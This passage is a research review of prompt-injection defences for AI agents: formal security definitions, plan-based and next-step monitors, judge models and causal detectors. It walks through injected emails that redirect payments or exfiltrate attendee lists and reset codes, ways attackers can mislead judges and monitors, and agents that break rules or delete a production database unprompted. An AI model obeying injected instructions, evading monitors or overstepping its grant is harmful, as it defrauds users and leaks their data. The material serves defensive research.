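Noninterference is a condition on what an attacker can learn. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, applies it to agents as follows. Take any two runs in which the attacker sends the same content and only the user's private data differ. The attacker must observe the same thing in both. If Act(*r*) is what the attacker sends in run *r* and Obs(*r*) is what the attacker observes, then for all runs *r*₁ and *r*₂

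Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) ⇒ Obs(*r*₁) = Obs(*r*₂)

A security automaton can't express noninterference, because it follows only one run and noninterference is defined by comparing two runs. A monitor can guarantee noninterference only by being stricter than necessary, for example by blocking all outgoing messages.

Noninterference also rules out agents that people want. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. A different calendar produces a different reply, so the assistant violates noninterference when it works as intended. Developers can add exceptions, called declassification, for information that the agent may release. They have to write separate exceptions for each task, which define what the agent may disclose but don't show how much of the disclosed information is due to an injection.

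A similar condition for actions would require that untrusted content never influence what the agent does. This would forbid the payment to the attacker's account, but also the genuine payment, because the agent gets the amount from the caterer's email.

### Relative security

Dongol argues that it is also imprecise to call an agent insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction. If the attacker's email tells the calendar assistant to send the user's availability, and it does, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

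Dongol instead proposes relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. A trusted planner writes the plan before the agent reads any such content, and the plan may contain branches that depend on what the agent finds. The agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. The idea comes from research on processors that guess which instructions they will need and execute them early, where the reference is a processor that executes instructions in order.

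A leak consists of two runs with the same attacker input and different observations. If Sec(*r*) is the private data in run *r*, then

leak(*r*₁, *r*₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇔ Sec(*r*₁) = σ₁ ∧ Sec(*r*₂) = σ₂ ∧ Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) ∧ Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂)

An agent leaks the pair (σ₁, σ₂) if the attacker can tell from its behaviour whether the private data are σ₁ or σ₂. For each pair the real agent leaks, the reference agent must have two runs that leak the same pair, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may send the reference agent something different from what the real agent received.

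In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but tells the agent to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. If the calendar is either *c*₁ or *c*₂, the attacker learns which one it is. The reference agent would send nothing in response to this email, but it would reveal the same information in response to a genuine meeting request. Relative security therefore accepts the leak, even though the agent broke Alice's rule by sending her calendar to someone who hadn't requested a meeting.

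In the Reset Code example, the agent can also read a private reset code, and the injected text asks it to include the code in its reply. The attacker can now distinguish one code from another. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so the agent is not relatively secure.

Dongol points out a weakness in relative security. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and tells them only whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the real agent send the whole number. Relative security allows this leak because the outsider could already have distinguished any two candidate numbers by guessing one of them. Yet for a four-digit number, the attacker gets in one message what might otherwise take thousands of guesses. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules out the leak because it requires the reference agent's input to be independent of the secret.

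### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor rule that withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol's fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the fence withdraws every tool an injection could call and nothing later restores those tools. The monitor silently denies each injected call, so the attacker sees nothing, and the agent then continues with the same plan as the reference agent. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, verified the result, which rests on several assumptions:

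- Each injection causes a single tool call. A longer injected program could overwrite a value that the plan later sends.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't look at a secret or at the monitor's answers to decide when to obey.
- Trusted software carries out the plan, and the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the permitted calls that reach it, but not their timing, and doesn't see denied calls.
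- The attacker can't answer a tool call. This excludes, for example, a search engine that the attacker runs.
- The run eventually ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem needs the further assumption that the model doesn't go on obeying injections for ever.

The theorem also compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of calls between consecutive reads. An agent that reveals a secret through the number of messages it sends can therefore pass.

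The restriction on the agent's tools has to take effect no later than the first untrusted read. If the agent reads an email and loses its sending tool one step later, an injected call can use that step to send out private data from the agent's memory.

This protection can also block legitimate work. The caterer agent has to pay and reply after it reads the email, so blocking those tools would stop both the attack and the task. Under relative security, this isn't a failure, because the reference agent loses the same tools. Even a monitor that denied every call would satisfy the definition, so developers have to measure separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

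User approval can keep the tools available if the user approves the exact call. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor treats this as permission to use the email tool once. The injected call uses that permission first to send private data, so the monitor blocks Alice's reply. If the monitor permits only the exact message that Alice approved, the attacker can receive nothing else. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data match the approved reply.

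Dongol's framework covers only leaks. It excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. It also excludes agents that choose every call as they go, like Browser-use, because they have no plan fixed before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

### Three calls from the caterer example

To apply all three definitions, we have to give the caterer agent a fixed plan. Suppose the plan is to look up the vendor, read the email, pay the invoiced amount to the account in the company's records, send the caterer the purchase order number, and report to Jane. Suppose also that the agent's grant lets it pay accounts in those records and email Jane and any address in the forwarded message, with no restriction on what the emails contain. The agent has access to the attendee list, and the attacker can read anything that arrives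 at the outside addresses.

| Call | Under this grant | Noninterference | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice into the new account | Deviation | No violation | No violation |
| Email the attendee list to the outside address | Permitted | Violation | Violation |
| Send the caterer the purchase order number | Permitted | Violation | No violation |

The payment, the most costly of the three calls, breaks the grant because the new account isn't in the company's records. The other two definitions are based on what the attacker learns. The payment doesn't violate them as long as the transfer reveals nothing private, because the amount and account number both came from the email.

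The attendee list is the opposite case. The grant restricts only the recipient, so it allows the email, but the attacker learns private data that the reference agent would never send. The purchase order number is also private, so sending it violates noninterference, but not relative security, because the plan includes sending it.

These verdicts depend on the grant and the plan. A grant that prohibited sending personal data to outsiders would also prevent the agent from sending the attendee list. If the plan instead told the agent to send any list the caterer asked for, the reference agent would send the attendee list too, so the leak would be allowed under relative security. The user's request, to take care of whatever is outstanding, is closer to this looser plan. Someone still has to decide what the request permits before any of the definitions are useful.

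### Deviations without an attacker

Even a clear deviation doesn't prove an attack. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the production database to free up storage space. The agent is still pursuing its assigned goal, and no attacker is needed.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack partly by what caused the agent's action. An indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's objective. An agent that makes a mistake on its own may also fail to serve that objective, but this isn't an injection because the agent didn't follow an unauthorised instruction. Paying the genuine invoice isn't an attack under this definition or in the common-sense meaning of the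 word, because it serves the user's objective even though the details came from the caterer.

Applying the definition requires knowing which input led to an action. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that identifies this input, but acknowledge that real systems can only infer it from the behaviour of a neural network. Causal detectors try to make this inference. A monitor that only enforces a policy doesn't need to know the cause, but someone must know it afterwards to decide whether to search the agent's memory for poisoned entries or correct an ordinary error.

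Aljumaily and colleagues measured how often agents break rules unprompted by running their tasks without injections. With no defence, Qwen2.5-7B made no unauthorised calls in 78 runs, but Qwen2.5-1.5B made them in 40% of its runs, so a detector that treated every deviation as an attack would raise a false alarm in each of those. Adding the strictest monitor reduced the smaller model's violations to zero and raised its task completion rate from 50% to 71%, because the monitor blocked the model's own bad calls. Aljumaily and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about frontier models from these results, as both models are very small by current standards.

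Larger models make such mistakes too, although the available tests involve different rules. Kang and colleagues gave three models 24 airline tasks in which the customer asked for something company policy prohibited. Nobody was attacking the agent, and the policy was in its instructions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each handled 18 of the tasks correctly in all four attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 23. With the model-based checker and a checklist for each tool, all three models did so for all 24.

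In those tasks, the agent had the policy and could have followed it, but sometimes the relevant facts are missing from everything the agent can see. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay and staffing information that only HR and managers may read. HR has put it in the folder temporarily, and neither its name nor the folder listing mentions the restriction. The agent shares the folder and so breaks company policy.

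Wu and Gong built a benchmark of such cases, PhantomPolicy, and tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 60 risky requests each. The models broke the hidden policy in 286 of 300 cases. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt but still withheld the facts about particular files and people, violations fell to 122 of 300, ranging from 15 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 of 60 for GPT-5.4 nano.

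The first figure is probably higher than it would be with a neutral prompt, because the researchers told the models to be fast and proactive and to avoid unnecessary questions. The improvement with the rules in the prompt is also hard to interpret, because Wu and Gong counted violations rather than needless refusals on the matching safe requests. Some of the improvement may come from models becoming more cautious in general.

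The same problem affects detectors. A simple filter that searched the visible content for sensitive terms and figures caught only 40% of the violations. Wu and Gong also built a checker with access to a complete record of who may see which documents. It caught 267 of 304 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 295 safe runs. In the caterer example, a rule against sharing attendees' access needs might exist only in an HR database. A detector that reads the email and the agent's calls but not that database could not identify sending the list as a violation, whether or not an attacker had asked for it.

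## Can actions be checked against a plan derived from the user's request?

Few users write a policy before each task, but they all write a request, which an attacker who controls only an email or a web page can't change. Several detectors therefore use the request to work out what the agent should do, and check each proposed tool call against that. Some have a model write a reference plan without reading untrusted content. Others skip the plan and have a second model judge whether each action serves the user's goal.

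### Matching calls to a complete plan

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, add two models to the agent. The first is an isolated planner, which receives only the user's instruction *I* and the tool definitions *T*. It produces a reference set of actions:

*S* = *P*(*I*, *T*) = {*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ}

Each action consists of a tool name and argument values. The planner receives nothing the agent has retrieved, so an attacker's text can't affect the set of planned actions.

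The agent then works as usual, and PlanGuard intercepts every call. The first stage applies a fixed rule:

- If the call is identical to one in the reference set, it goes ahead.
- If the tool doesn't appear in the set at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool appears but the arguments differ, the call goes to the second stage.

In the second stage, a verifier model uses the instruction, the reference set, the call and the agent's stated reasoning to decide whether the difference between the call and the reference set is harmless. For example, the planner may write a date as "last_week" and the agent as "lastweek". If the arguments depart from what the user wanted, PlanGuard blocks the call.

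Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, planner and verifier. Because current models refuse many injected commands on their own, Gong and Deng told the agent that it must execute any command it found in a tool result. The undefended agent carried out 72.8% of the attacks, and PlanGuard reduced this to zero. The first stage alone also stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27% of benign cases in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the second stage reduced the false alarm rates to 1.0% and 3.3%.

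The perfect score is weak evidence about attacks that change only the arguments of a tool call. InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attacks, so most attacks probably need a tool that the planner had no reason to list. An attacker who can use a tool already in the plan only has to get past the verifier. Gong and Deng acknowledge this difficulty with the request "Pay the bill in the email", where the planner can expect a payment but doesn't know the payee or the amount.

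They also argue that an attacker would struggle to send the verifier a message through an argument, because software rejects extra text in a date or account field. But an email body has no such format. The verifier also reads the agent's reasoning, which the agent writes after reading the attacker's text.

### Letting the plan change

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of strictly enforcing a complete plan. Its planner turns the request into an ordered list of tool calls, each with a checklist of the required arguments and where their values should come from. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, the checklist catches a booking from London to New York, even though the agent has called the right tool.

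With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, enforcing the plan cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.1%, but it also cut benign utility from 63.6% to 43.2%. The drop in utility was sharp on tasks that needed three or more steps, since the planner had to predict more of what the agent would find.

DRIFT therefore includes a validator for calls that depart from the plan. A model first classifies the tool as Read, Write or Execute. Read tools only retrieve information, Write tools change data, and Execute tools interact with outside parties, for example by sending an email. The validator approves any Read call. For Write and Execute calls, a model judges whether the call fits the user's original intent. DRIFT adds the call to the plan if it fits, and otherwise requests the user's approval. In the experiments, these requests counted as refusals. The validator raised benign utility to 58.5%, but also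 raised the attack success rate to 5.4%.

A third component, the isolator, inspects each tool result before it enters the agent's memory and masks instructions that conflict with the request. It can stop injections that cause no unusual tool call, such as an instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer. With all three components, the attack success rate was 1.4% and benign utility 57.3%. The isolator on its own reduced the attack success rate to 9.0% and lowered utility by only two percentage points, so filtering text provides much of the protection.

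Approving every Read call is risky because a tool that retrieves information can also send it. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, which documents open-source protections for agents, describes a travel agent that reads a poisoned review site, summarises the user's chat history and puts the summary in a web address. When the agent requests that address, it sends the user's data to the attacker. DRIFT's protection here depends on whether its model classifies the web tool as Read or Execute.

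A plan that can grow also gives the attacker a new target. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to change the policy if its updates depend on untrusted content. The isolator is meant to prevent this, but it is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text.

### Checking where each argument came from

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, concentrate on calls that use the right tool with an argument from the wrong place. Their system, AuthGraph, compares two graphs. A planner that receives only the request and the list of tools writes the first, called the authorization graph. It contains the expected sequence of calls and an allowed source for each security-critical argument:

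- the user's own words
- an exact value in the result of a named tool
- something the agent derived from a named tool's result, such as a summary
- any source, if the user left the choice to the agent

Another model builds the second graph from the agent's actual run, including whatever the attacker wrote.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. An attacker has altered a hotel listing to include a false flight code and an instruction to visit a web page. The authorization graph allows only flight codes from the flight search, so using a code from the hotel listing breaks the rule, even though the agent is right to call the booking tool.

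A checker goes through the two sequences of calls side by side and applies three tests:

1. If the agent has completed every planned step and calls a tool outside the authorised set, the checker blocks it without consulting a model.
2. If the tool differs from the expected one, a model classifies the deviation as a legitimate extra step, a legitimate skipped step or suspicious. In the example, looking at the calendar early is a legitimate extra step, and opening the attacker's page is suspicious.
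3. If the tool is authorised, the checker compares each argument with its declared source. For exact values, it searches the named tool's result and consults a model only if it finds no match.

With all three tests, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 1%. It rose to 12% without the first test, 21% without the second and 18% without the third.

The second graph seems to contribute less than the paper's title suggests, and an ordinary log of tool calls might work equally well. The checker takes only the sequence of calls from the graph. It looks for argument values in the original tool results, because the attacker may have misled the model that built the graph.

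The published prompt for the third test also conflicts with the paper's account of the flight example. Under this prompt, the model may reject a value only if the authorised source contains an injected instruction to use that value and the model can quote it. Being unable to trace the value is not enough. The false flight code came from the hotel listing, so the flight search results contain no such instruction. As written, the prompt should lead the model to accept the code.

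When later steps depend on data the agent has not yet retrieved, the planner can mark a step for replanning and list the tools the agent may use afterwards. When the agent reaches that step, the planner reads the new tool result and writes the remaining steps. Software then checks that those steps use only the listed tools. The planner is no longer isolated from untrusted content after this point, but the list still limits which steps an attacker can make it add.

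Wang, Li and Tian exclude cases in which the user has told the agent to act on what it reads. In one, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a certain folder. An attacker has added a line to a file there telling the agent to invite a different address. The normal and attacked runs use the same tools and types of source, so checking those features can't distinguish them. The researchers argue that the user chose to trust the file and that the agent stayed within its authority. But the user trusted the file to supply Alice's address, not to replace Alice with somebody else.

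The researchers estimate that about 40% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer and more open-ended tasks, delegate trust in this way. Only two of 60 samples led to missed attacks, and they left both out of their results.

### Predicting only the next step

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against a prediction made one step earlier, rather than a plan for the whole task. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, it also names one to three tools it might plausibly use next. It doesn't predict their arguments, because those usually depend on the result of the current call. If the next call uses a tool the agent didn't name, the call is investigated, and the agent can still use the tool if the investigation finds nothing.

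The agent predicts its next step before it reads the result of the current call, so an injection in that result can't influence that prediction. It can influence later predictions, because by then the injected text is in the agent's history. ActGuard prompts the agent not to predict tools that would serve only an unrelated goal in external content, but the agent may not always follow that instruction.

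When the agent calls an unexpected tool, ActGuard splits the earlier tool results into short chunks and retrieves the five most relevant to the call. It hides each chunk in turn and measures how this changes the preference for the unexpected tool *f* over the most plausible predicted tool *g*. Let *L*(*f* | *H*) be the log-probability of *f*'s name, averaged over its tokens, given the user's request and the history *H*. The score for chunk *s* is then

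Δ(*s*) = [*L*(*f* | *H*) − *L*(*f* | *H* without *s*)] − [*L*(*g* | *H*) − *L*(*g* | *H* without *s*)]

A positive score means the chunk favoured the unexpected tool. Suppose hiding a line of an email lowers *L* for the email tool from −0.5 to −2.0 and raises it for the payment tool from −1.5 to −0.7. The score is 1.5 − (−0.8) = 2.3, which suggests the line was steering the agent towards the email tool. By default, a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplies these probabilities, so the score is only a guide to what influenced the agent.

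If the agent calls an expected tool, ActGuard skips this calculation and searches earlier tool results for text similar to the call's arguments, such as an address or an account number. This step is needed because an attacker can often achieve a goal with an expected tool. Removing the step raised the attack success rate in one part of AgentDyn from 3.0% to 24.5%.

In both cases, ActGuard sends the chunks it has singled out to a verifier model, together with the neighbouring text, the user's request, the proposed call and the earlier tool results. If the verifier finds no injection, the call proceeds. Otherwise ActGuard hides only the chunks the verifier identified as malicious and has the agent choose its action again. It allows two such repairs per action.

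The researchers also compared next-step predictions with complete plans. Without attacks, next-step predictions were right 59 to 72% of the time, depending on the model, while complete plans matched 10 to 16% of runs. Under attack, next-step predictions were right 54 to 70% of the time, and complete plans never matched. The comparison favours next-step predictions because a complete plan has to get every step right. But the agent still often called a tool that it hadn't predicted one step earlier, so an unexpected tool call is weak evidence of an attack.

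### How well the plan-based checks perform

The table shows results from each group's own experiments.

| Detector | Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, without and with the detector | Benign utility, without and with the detector | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard, by Gong and Deng | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8% and 0% | Not measured; 1.5% false alarms | One planning call, plus a verifier call when arguments differ |
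| DRIFT, by Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% and 1.4% | 63.6% and 57.3% | 2.9 times the tokens in total |
| AuthGraph, by Wang, Li and Tian | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% and 1% | 79% and 76% | 1.9 times the time and 4.2 times the tokens |
| ActGuard, by Wang, Gu and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% and 2.1% | 46.7% and 48.3% | About twice the time and a quarter more in token costs |

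These figures can't be used to rank the detectors, even where the benchmark is the same. For an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 17% in the AuthGraph experiments, 31% in DRIFT's and 34% in ActGuard's. Differences in how each group set up the agent and the attacks therefore outweigh the one or two percentage points between the defended systems.

The balance between security and utility also changes with the model. On AgentDyn, attacks on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded only 5.4% of the time without a defence. ActGuard reduced this to zero, but benign utility fell from 70% to 60%. ActGuard's prompt also warns the agent never to follow external instructions that change its goal, and the experiments don't separate the effect of this warning from that of the detector. Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute their timing figures to DeepSeek-V4-Flash,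 but the success rates beside them are those of the GPT-4o-mini runs.

The agent's utility depended heavily on which model ActGuard used as its verifier. Under attack, the agent completed 47.5% of AgentDyn tasks with GPT-5-mini but 24.0% with GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o-mini hid more harmless text. The attack success rate was about 2% with either model.

### Judging each action against the user's goal

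A simpler approach is to give a second model the user's goal and have it judge each action directly. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, developed an early version. Task Shield extracts the user's objectives *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ from the user's messages. It then extracts every instruction *e* from the agent's messages and the tool results, and counts each tool call as an instruction too. A model scores how much *e* contributes to each objective, from 0 to 1, and Task Shield adds up the scores:

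*C*(*e*) = *c*(*e*, *t*₁) + … + *c*(*e*, *t*ₙ)

If the total is zero, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. Task Shield blocks a misaligned tool call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's objectives. If a tool result contains the misaligned instruction, the agent receives the result with the warning attached.

On AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised utility under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. The same model served as agent and judge, so an injection that misled one might also have misled the other. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models might perform worse as judges and that attackers could adapt to the defence.

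The scoring rule is lenient and passes any instruction that contributes at all to the user's goal. Jia and colleagues need some leniency for requests such as "Complete my to-do list tasks", where the tool result supplies the tasks. If the list includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries, both contribute to the request, but so would an item that an attacker added.

Meta's LlamaFirewall includes a similar judge, called AlignmentCheck. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the judge checks the agent's entire execution trace, including its chain of thought, against the user's stated objective. The judge's prompt includes a few worked examples. Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* shows the output for an agent that books an appointment, sends a confirmation and then tries to attach a malicious file. The output describes the agent's actions, explains why the attachment doesn't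 fit the request, and concludes that the agent is compromised. LlamaFirewall then requires a human decision.

Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, but Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, call its AlignmentCheck component "still experimental". AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of their work. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.9% of the time with AlignmentCheck alone and 17.6% of the time without protection.

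OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a comparable judge for developers, which checks each tool call before the agent executes it and each tool result afterwards. With GPT-4.1-mini, the default model, the judge caught 98.6% of misaligned cases in a synthetic test set at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The median check took about 1.5 seconds. But the documented examples are easy to recognise, such as an agent that has to schedule a meeting and also retrieves the user's bank accounts. By design, the judge doesn't flag reasonable actions that help with the user's goal, and the caterer's two injected requests look like such actions.

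### What a judge can read

A judge that reads untrusted text faces the same problem as the agent, because an attacker can write instructions for the judge too. Often the attacker only needs to give a reason why the action serves the user's goal, such as the claim that the caterer has changed banks. A judge that accepts this claim will treat the new account as the right one to pay.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) criticises several defences for basing their decisions on text that the attacker controls. It lists Task Shield among methods that put the user's task in the prompt but never check that the next action follows from it. But Jia and colleagues describe Task Shield as scoring every tool call against the user's objectives. The broader criticism still applies, because the scoring model considers the conversation history,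 including tool results.

The agent's chain of thought can also mislead AlignmentCheck. An agent that has accepted the attacker's explanation may repeat it as its own reasoning, so the judge reads the claim without the context that would make it suspicious. The reasoning may also omit evidence the judge needs. Laddha and colleagues found that when models choose between conflicting instructions, they seldom mention doing so.

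ActGuard's verifier must read suspicious text to decide whether to hide it. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this by adding an instruction telling safety auditors to classify the text as harmless. The attack success rate didn't rise, but they tested only one fixed instruction, and an attacker who can try many may find a better one.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's User Alignment Critic for Chrome, a separate Gemini model that reviews each action after the main model has planned it. The Critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a web page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the Critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the planning model. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

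Parker gives no success rates and doesn't specify what the metadata contains. If it includes the text the agent is about to send or the address it is about to visit, the attacker may still have influenced those through the planning model. The Critic also has less information, so it can detect that buying a laptop doesn't fit a request for a T-shirt, but it couldn't read the caterer's email to check whether the caterer had asked for something. Chrome's agent is also supposed to ask the user's permission before making payments or sending messages, which would give the user a chance to notice either of the attacker's requests.

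### The caterer's email under two checks

A whole-plan check and a next-step check would treat the caterer's email differently. Suppose the agent has separate tools for email, files, vendor records and payments. From the user's request, an isolated planner could predict that the agent will open the forwarded email, look up the vendor, make a payment and write to Jane. It couldn't predict the account number, the amount or what else the caterer wants. Suppose also that the caterer has genuinely asked for the purchase order number, which the agent has to find in a file.

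The table applies the published rules of PlanGuard and ActGuard to this case. The outcomes are predictions from those rules, not experimental results.

| Call | Whole-plan check, using PlanGuard's rules | Next-step check, using ActGuard's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file with the purchase order number (legitimate) | Blocks it, because the plan has no file tool | Investigates if the file tool is unexpected; the verifier should allow it |
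| Email the number to the caterer (legitimate) | Sends it to the verifier, because the plan has only an email to Jane | Checks the source of the arguments; the verifier should allow it |
| Pay the caterer's real account (legitimate) | Sends it to the verifier, which has no account number to compare | Checks the source of the arguments; the verifier should allow it |
| Pay the new account (injected) | Sends it to the verifier, which has no account number to compare | Finds the line with the new account, but the verifier will probably allow it |
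| Open the attendee list (injected) | Blocks it, because the plan has no file tool | Investigates if the file tool is unexpected; the verifier may flag the caterer's line |
| Email the attendee list (injected) | Sends it to the verifier, because the plan has only an email to Jane | Checks the source of the arguments; the verifier may flag the disclosure |

The whole-plan check stops the theft of the attendee list when the agent tries to open the file, because the plan includes no file tool. It stops the search for the purchase order number for the same reason, so the agent can't complete the user's task. If the planner had included a file tool, both calls would have gone to the verifier.

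ActGuard can keep the legitimate search because it investigates unexpected tools instead of blocking them outright. But it will probably miss the fraudulent payment. The agent was likely to use the payment tool anyway, so ActGuard checks where the account number came from and traces it to the attacker's line. But the verifier's prompt includes a very similar example of harmless text, in which the user asks to pay a bill and a tool result states the account to pay. Treating such text as harmless is sensible for most bills, but it also lets the attacker supply the account number.

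AuthGraph's rules could catch this payment if the planner required the account number to come from the company's vendor records, which don't contain the attacker's number. However, the user never mentioned vendor records, and a planner that named the email as the source would authorise the new account. The paper's exclusion covers the caterer's other requests, since the user has told the agent to act on them.

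The attendee list is harder for ActGuard to judge. Under its prompt, a request is an injection if it seeks sensitive data for an unauthorised recipient or adds work that the user's task doesn't require, unless it is a normal step in that task. The user asked the agent to take care of what the caterer wanted, so the verifier has to decide whether the request for the list is such a step.

Flagging harmless text by mistake would also cause problems. In the AgentDyn tests, about one in eight of the chunks that GPT-5-mini flagged was harmless. If the verifier flagged the caterer's question about the purchase order number, ActGuard would hide it from the agent. The agent could then pay the invoice and tell Jane that everything was done without answering the caterer.

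## Can a detector work out what caused an action?

ActGuard uses a small stand-in model to estimate which text influenced the agent. Other detectors run a similar test on the agent itself by removing or altering part of what it has read, letting it choose again, and comparing the two choices. The premise is that the user's request should drive each action, while untrusted content should supply only evidence and values, such as the amount on an invoice.

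*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases two definitions on this premise. A tool call is intent-supported if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far. It is observation-driven if the agent would make it only because untrusted content had more influence than the task warrants.

### One step and two re-runs

Suppose the caterer agent has read the email and opened the attendee list, and now proposes to email it to the outside address. A detector can re-run this step with the user's request hidden and the email kept, or with the request kept and the caterer's line about the list deleted. The table includes the agent's final message to Jane for comparison. All the probabilities are invented.

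| What the agent has to work from | Emails the attendee list | Tells Jane that everything is done |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the whole email | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The whole email without the request | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| The request and the email without the caterer's line | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The agent is almost as likely to send the email with the attendee list when the user's request is hidden, but it rarely sends it when the caterer's line is deleted, so the line is causing that action. The message to Jane shows the opposite pattern, because the agent sends it only if it has the user's request. MELON re-runs the agent with the request hidden, AttriGuard uses a gentler version of deleting the line, and AgentSentry combines the two approaches.

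### MELON hides the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from what a successful attack does to the agent's next action. Let *T* be the user's task, *A* the agent's earlier actions and *O* the tool results. If an injection in *O* has taken over, the next action *a* depends on little else:

P(*a* | *T*, *A*, *O*) ≈ P(*a* | *O*)

Without an attack, the task matters and the first probability is much larger than the second.

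At every step, MELON runs the agent a second time. For this masked run, it drops the earlier actions, joins all the tool results into one text, and replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt to summarise that text and carry out any instructions in it. If the text contains no instructions, the masked run should produce no tool calls. MELON stores any calls the run does produce in a cache.

The cache is necessary because the two runs may reach the attacker's goal at different times. The real agent may finish the user's task first, while the masked run has no other task and turns to the injection at once. MELON compares each call *c* that the real agent proposes with every cached call *h*. It converts both calls into short descriptions, represents these as vectors φ(*c*) and φ(*h*), and raises an alarm if

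φ(*c*) · φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|) > 0.8

For emails, the detector compares the recipients and ignores the message text. In tests, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 all gave attack success rates of about 1%. Comparing the agent's full responses instead of only its tool calls raised the rate to 17.3%.

The main experiments used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, with four standard injection styles. For GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%. Benign utility fell from 80.4% to 68.0%, and utility under attack from 69.1% to 58.8%, because MELON ends the run when it raises an alarm. Having GPT-4o inspect the tool results for malicious instructions instead gave an attack success rate of 1.3% and a utility under attack of only 20.8%. That detector stops a run whenever it detects an injection, even one the agent would have ignored.

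MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the extra delay can be small because the two runs can happen at the same time. MELON misses attacks that need no tool call, such as a recommendation in the agent's final answer. These made up 73% of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

The paper's subtitle calls the defence provable, but the proof covers a different version, which averages the results of *n* masked runs with different neutral prompts. If harmless actions have an average similarity of μ, the chance of a false alarm at threshold θ is at most exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²). The paper's example uses 100 prompts, μ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, which gives a bound of about 0.0003. The bound requires the runs to be independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same email 100 times. The matching bound on missed attacks also assumes that attacks produce high similarity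 on average, which a skilled attacker would try to avoid.

### AttriGuard weakens the untrusted content

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and reduces the influence of everything the agent has retrieved. Its ideal measure is the control effect of the retrieved content on a call *c*:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call normally, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability that it does so when the content still supplies facts but no longer steers it. If we use deleting the caterer's line as a rough stand-in for removing that steering, the invented figures give log(0.80/0.02) ≈ 3.7 for the attendee list and log(0.95/0.94) ≈ 0.01 for the message to Jane.

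It would be circular to produce the second version of the content by removing whatever caused the call, since the test is supposed to find that cause. AttriGuard therefore weakens all retrieved text in the same way, whatever call the agent has proposed. A language model rewrites the text at one of three levels:

1. It turns structured data and anything resembling a function call into ordinary sentences.
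2. It also changes instructions addressed to the reader into third-person statements, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
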